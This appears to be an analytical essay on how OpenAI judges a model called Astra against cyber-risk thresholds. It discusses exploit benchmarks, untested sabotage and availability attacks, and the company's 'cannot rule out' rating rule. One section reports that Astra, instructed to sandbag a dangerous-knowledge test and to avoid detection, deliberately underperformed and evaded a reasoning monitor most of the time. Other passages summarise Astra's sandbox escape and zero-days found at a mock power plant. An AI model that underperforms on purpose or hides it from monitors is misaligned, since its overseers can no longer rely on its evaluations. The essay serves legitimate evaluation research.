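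One likely difference is that Astra worked more independently. OpenAI describes people using GPT-5.6 Cyber in their research, but its experts were not allowed to guide Astra. Another is how far the attacks went. An attacker could have used the V8 flaws to run code in the browser, but would still have needed to escape the browser's outer sandbox, which Astra did. On this reading, OpenAI gave more weight to complete attacks without guidance than to the number of systems affected. That is a sensible way to judge danger, but a reader would expect a threshold that contains the word "many" to depend more on the number of systems.

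The later results for GPT-6 Cyber do not settle the question either. Working exploits for 948 Linux flaws are strong evidence of skill, but they all concern one system, and the threshold depends on how many systems a model can defeat. The 81 Firefox flaws add a second system, and ETV Bharat reports that the model also identified 30 known Firefox flaws as more serious than people had thought. In a new test of web applications, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws, compared with 32% for Astra. Such evidence would be easier to judge if OpenAI published a list of the kinds of system it considers critical and said how many a model has to defeat.

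### Whether the tests cover theft, sabotage and disruption

Most of these tests end when the model gains access or runs code. The ExploitGym flag is protected information, so reading it is technically a breach of confidentiality, but the flag is valuable only as proof that the model controls the target. Wang and colleagues chose code execution because it is one of the most severe outcomes and makes many others possible, including theft of secrets.

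This shortcut is reasonable because someone who can run any program on a payroll server can usually copy, change or delete its records, so testing each action separately would add little.

The shortcut works less well for sabotage of complicated systems, because the ability to exploit V8 doesn't guarantee the other skills an attack requires. An intruder who controls the computers at a water plant may not know which settings would damage a pump or which alarms would warn the staff. A ransomware attacker has to find the backups before the victim restores from them.

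Cyber tests can also miss attacks on availability. ExploitBench treats a crash as an early step toward controlling a browser. But a crash might be all an attacker needs to shut down an ambulance service's server. The attacker could also flood the server with traffic, which requires no access to it. None of the main cyber benchmarks in Astra's system card measures how long a model could keep a service out of action.

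OpenAI's worst-case scenarios for Astra are disruption of industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and an intrusion into the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI uses them to judge how much time, money and expertise Astra would save an attacker. The company's benchmarks measure some of the skills these attacks would require, but not whether Astra could cause the final harm.

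A few results do involve changes to data. Irregular found that Astra could get a phone app with read-only access to text messages to alter or delete them. OpenAI mentions a flaw in a widely used cloud database that let anyone read and modify data without logging in. Both are losses of integrity, though they came from open-ended searches for flaws rather than a systematic test of sabotage.

The closest thing to a sabotage test is Dragos's work on a mock power plant. Help Net Security reports that the requests progressed from exploring the network to extracting sensitive data and controlling devices without authorisation. But the work was meant to test OpenAI's safeguards, and Dragos's account of what the model found concerns confidentiality. The two zero-days exposed the settings that protect equipment and the rules for when a circuit breaker cuts the power. An attacker could use this information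 to plan a blackout but would still have to carry it out.

Evaluators could measure sabotage directly on a range with simulated equipment by checking whether a pump fails, how long a service stays down, or whether staff notice that a model has changed their data. Such a test would take more work than checking a flag, and it would have to be realistic enough that success did not depend on quirks of the simulation.

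### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also have to assume that a model performs as well as it can in tests. The Insider reports that OpenAI still worries a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, so the company tries to make tests realistic. If a model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, it might receive a lower rating than its capabilities warrant.

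OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

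This does not show that Astra hid its ability in the cyber tests, because in this case OpenAI had instructed it to underperform and used tests of knowledge and programming rather than exploits. Sandbagging is a reason to doubt a low rating, but it does not cast doubt on Astra's high rating, because a model cannot fake a working browser exploit that experts have checked.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

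OpenAI has a "cannot rule out" rule mainly because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may fail because it ran out of time, refused or had poor tools, and an attacker may later find a better way to use it. In one comparison on ExploitBench, OpenAI raised the limit from 300 turns to 600, and the gap between Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber narrowed, so the 300-turn result alone would have understated GPT-5.6 Cyber's ability.

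Waiting for proof can also be dangerous because safeguards take time to build. If OpenAI had strengthened its protections only after its experts finished testing Astra, the model might have run under weaker controls while it could already break into hardened systems.

The rule can be justified even when the model is probably below the threshold. Suppose extra safeguards would cost $20 million and prevent $1 billion in harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth the cost if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%.

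But OpenAI gives no such percentage. Almost nothing can be ruled out with certainty, since a test can never cover every target and every way of using a model. Two careful teams could look at the same results and disagree because one accepts a 1% risk of being wrong and the other accepts 10%. The decision therefore depends partly on a standard of proof that OpenAI has not made public, as well as on the public threshold.

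This rule also makes ratings harder to compare. A developer with poor tests can rule out less, so it should rate more models High than a developer with good tests would. Rating a model too high is safer than rating it too low, and the rule gives developers a reason to improve their tests, but customers and legislators may conclude that the developer with poor tests has more dangerous models.

The problem grows if a company applies the rule to every model. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning and testing as though each new model could reach High. This was sensible preparation, since it did not know which model would be the first to do so. But if it then labeled every model High, the label would no longer distinguish between them, and defenders might face restrictions on models that posed little danger.

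OpenAI could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the state of the evidence with each rating. It did this for Astra, announcing first that it could not rule out Critical and later that it believed the model met that threshold. Safeguards could begin with the first statement, and readers could still tell from the second that the evidence had changed.
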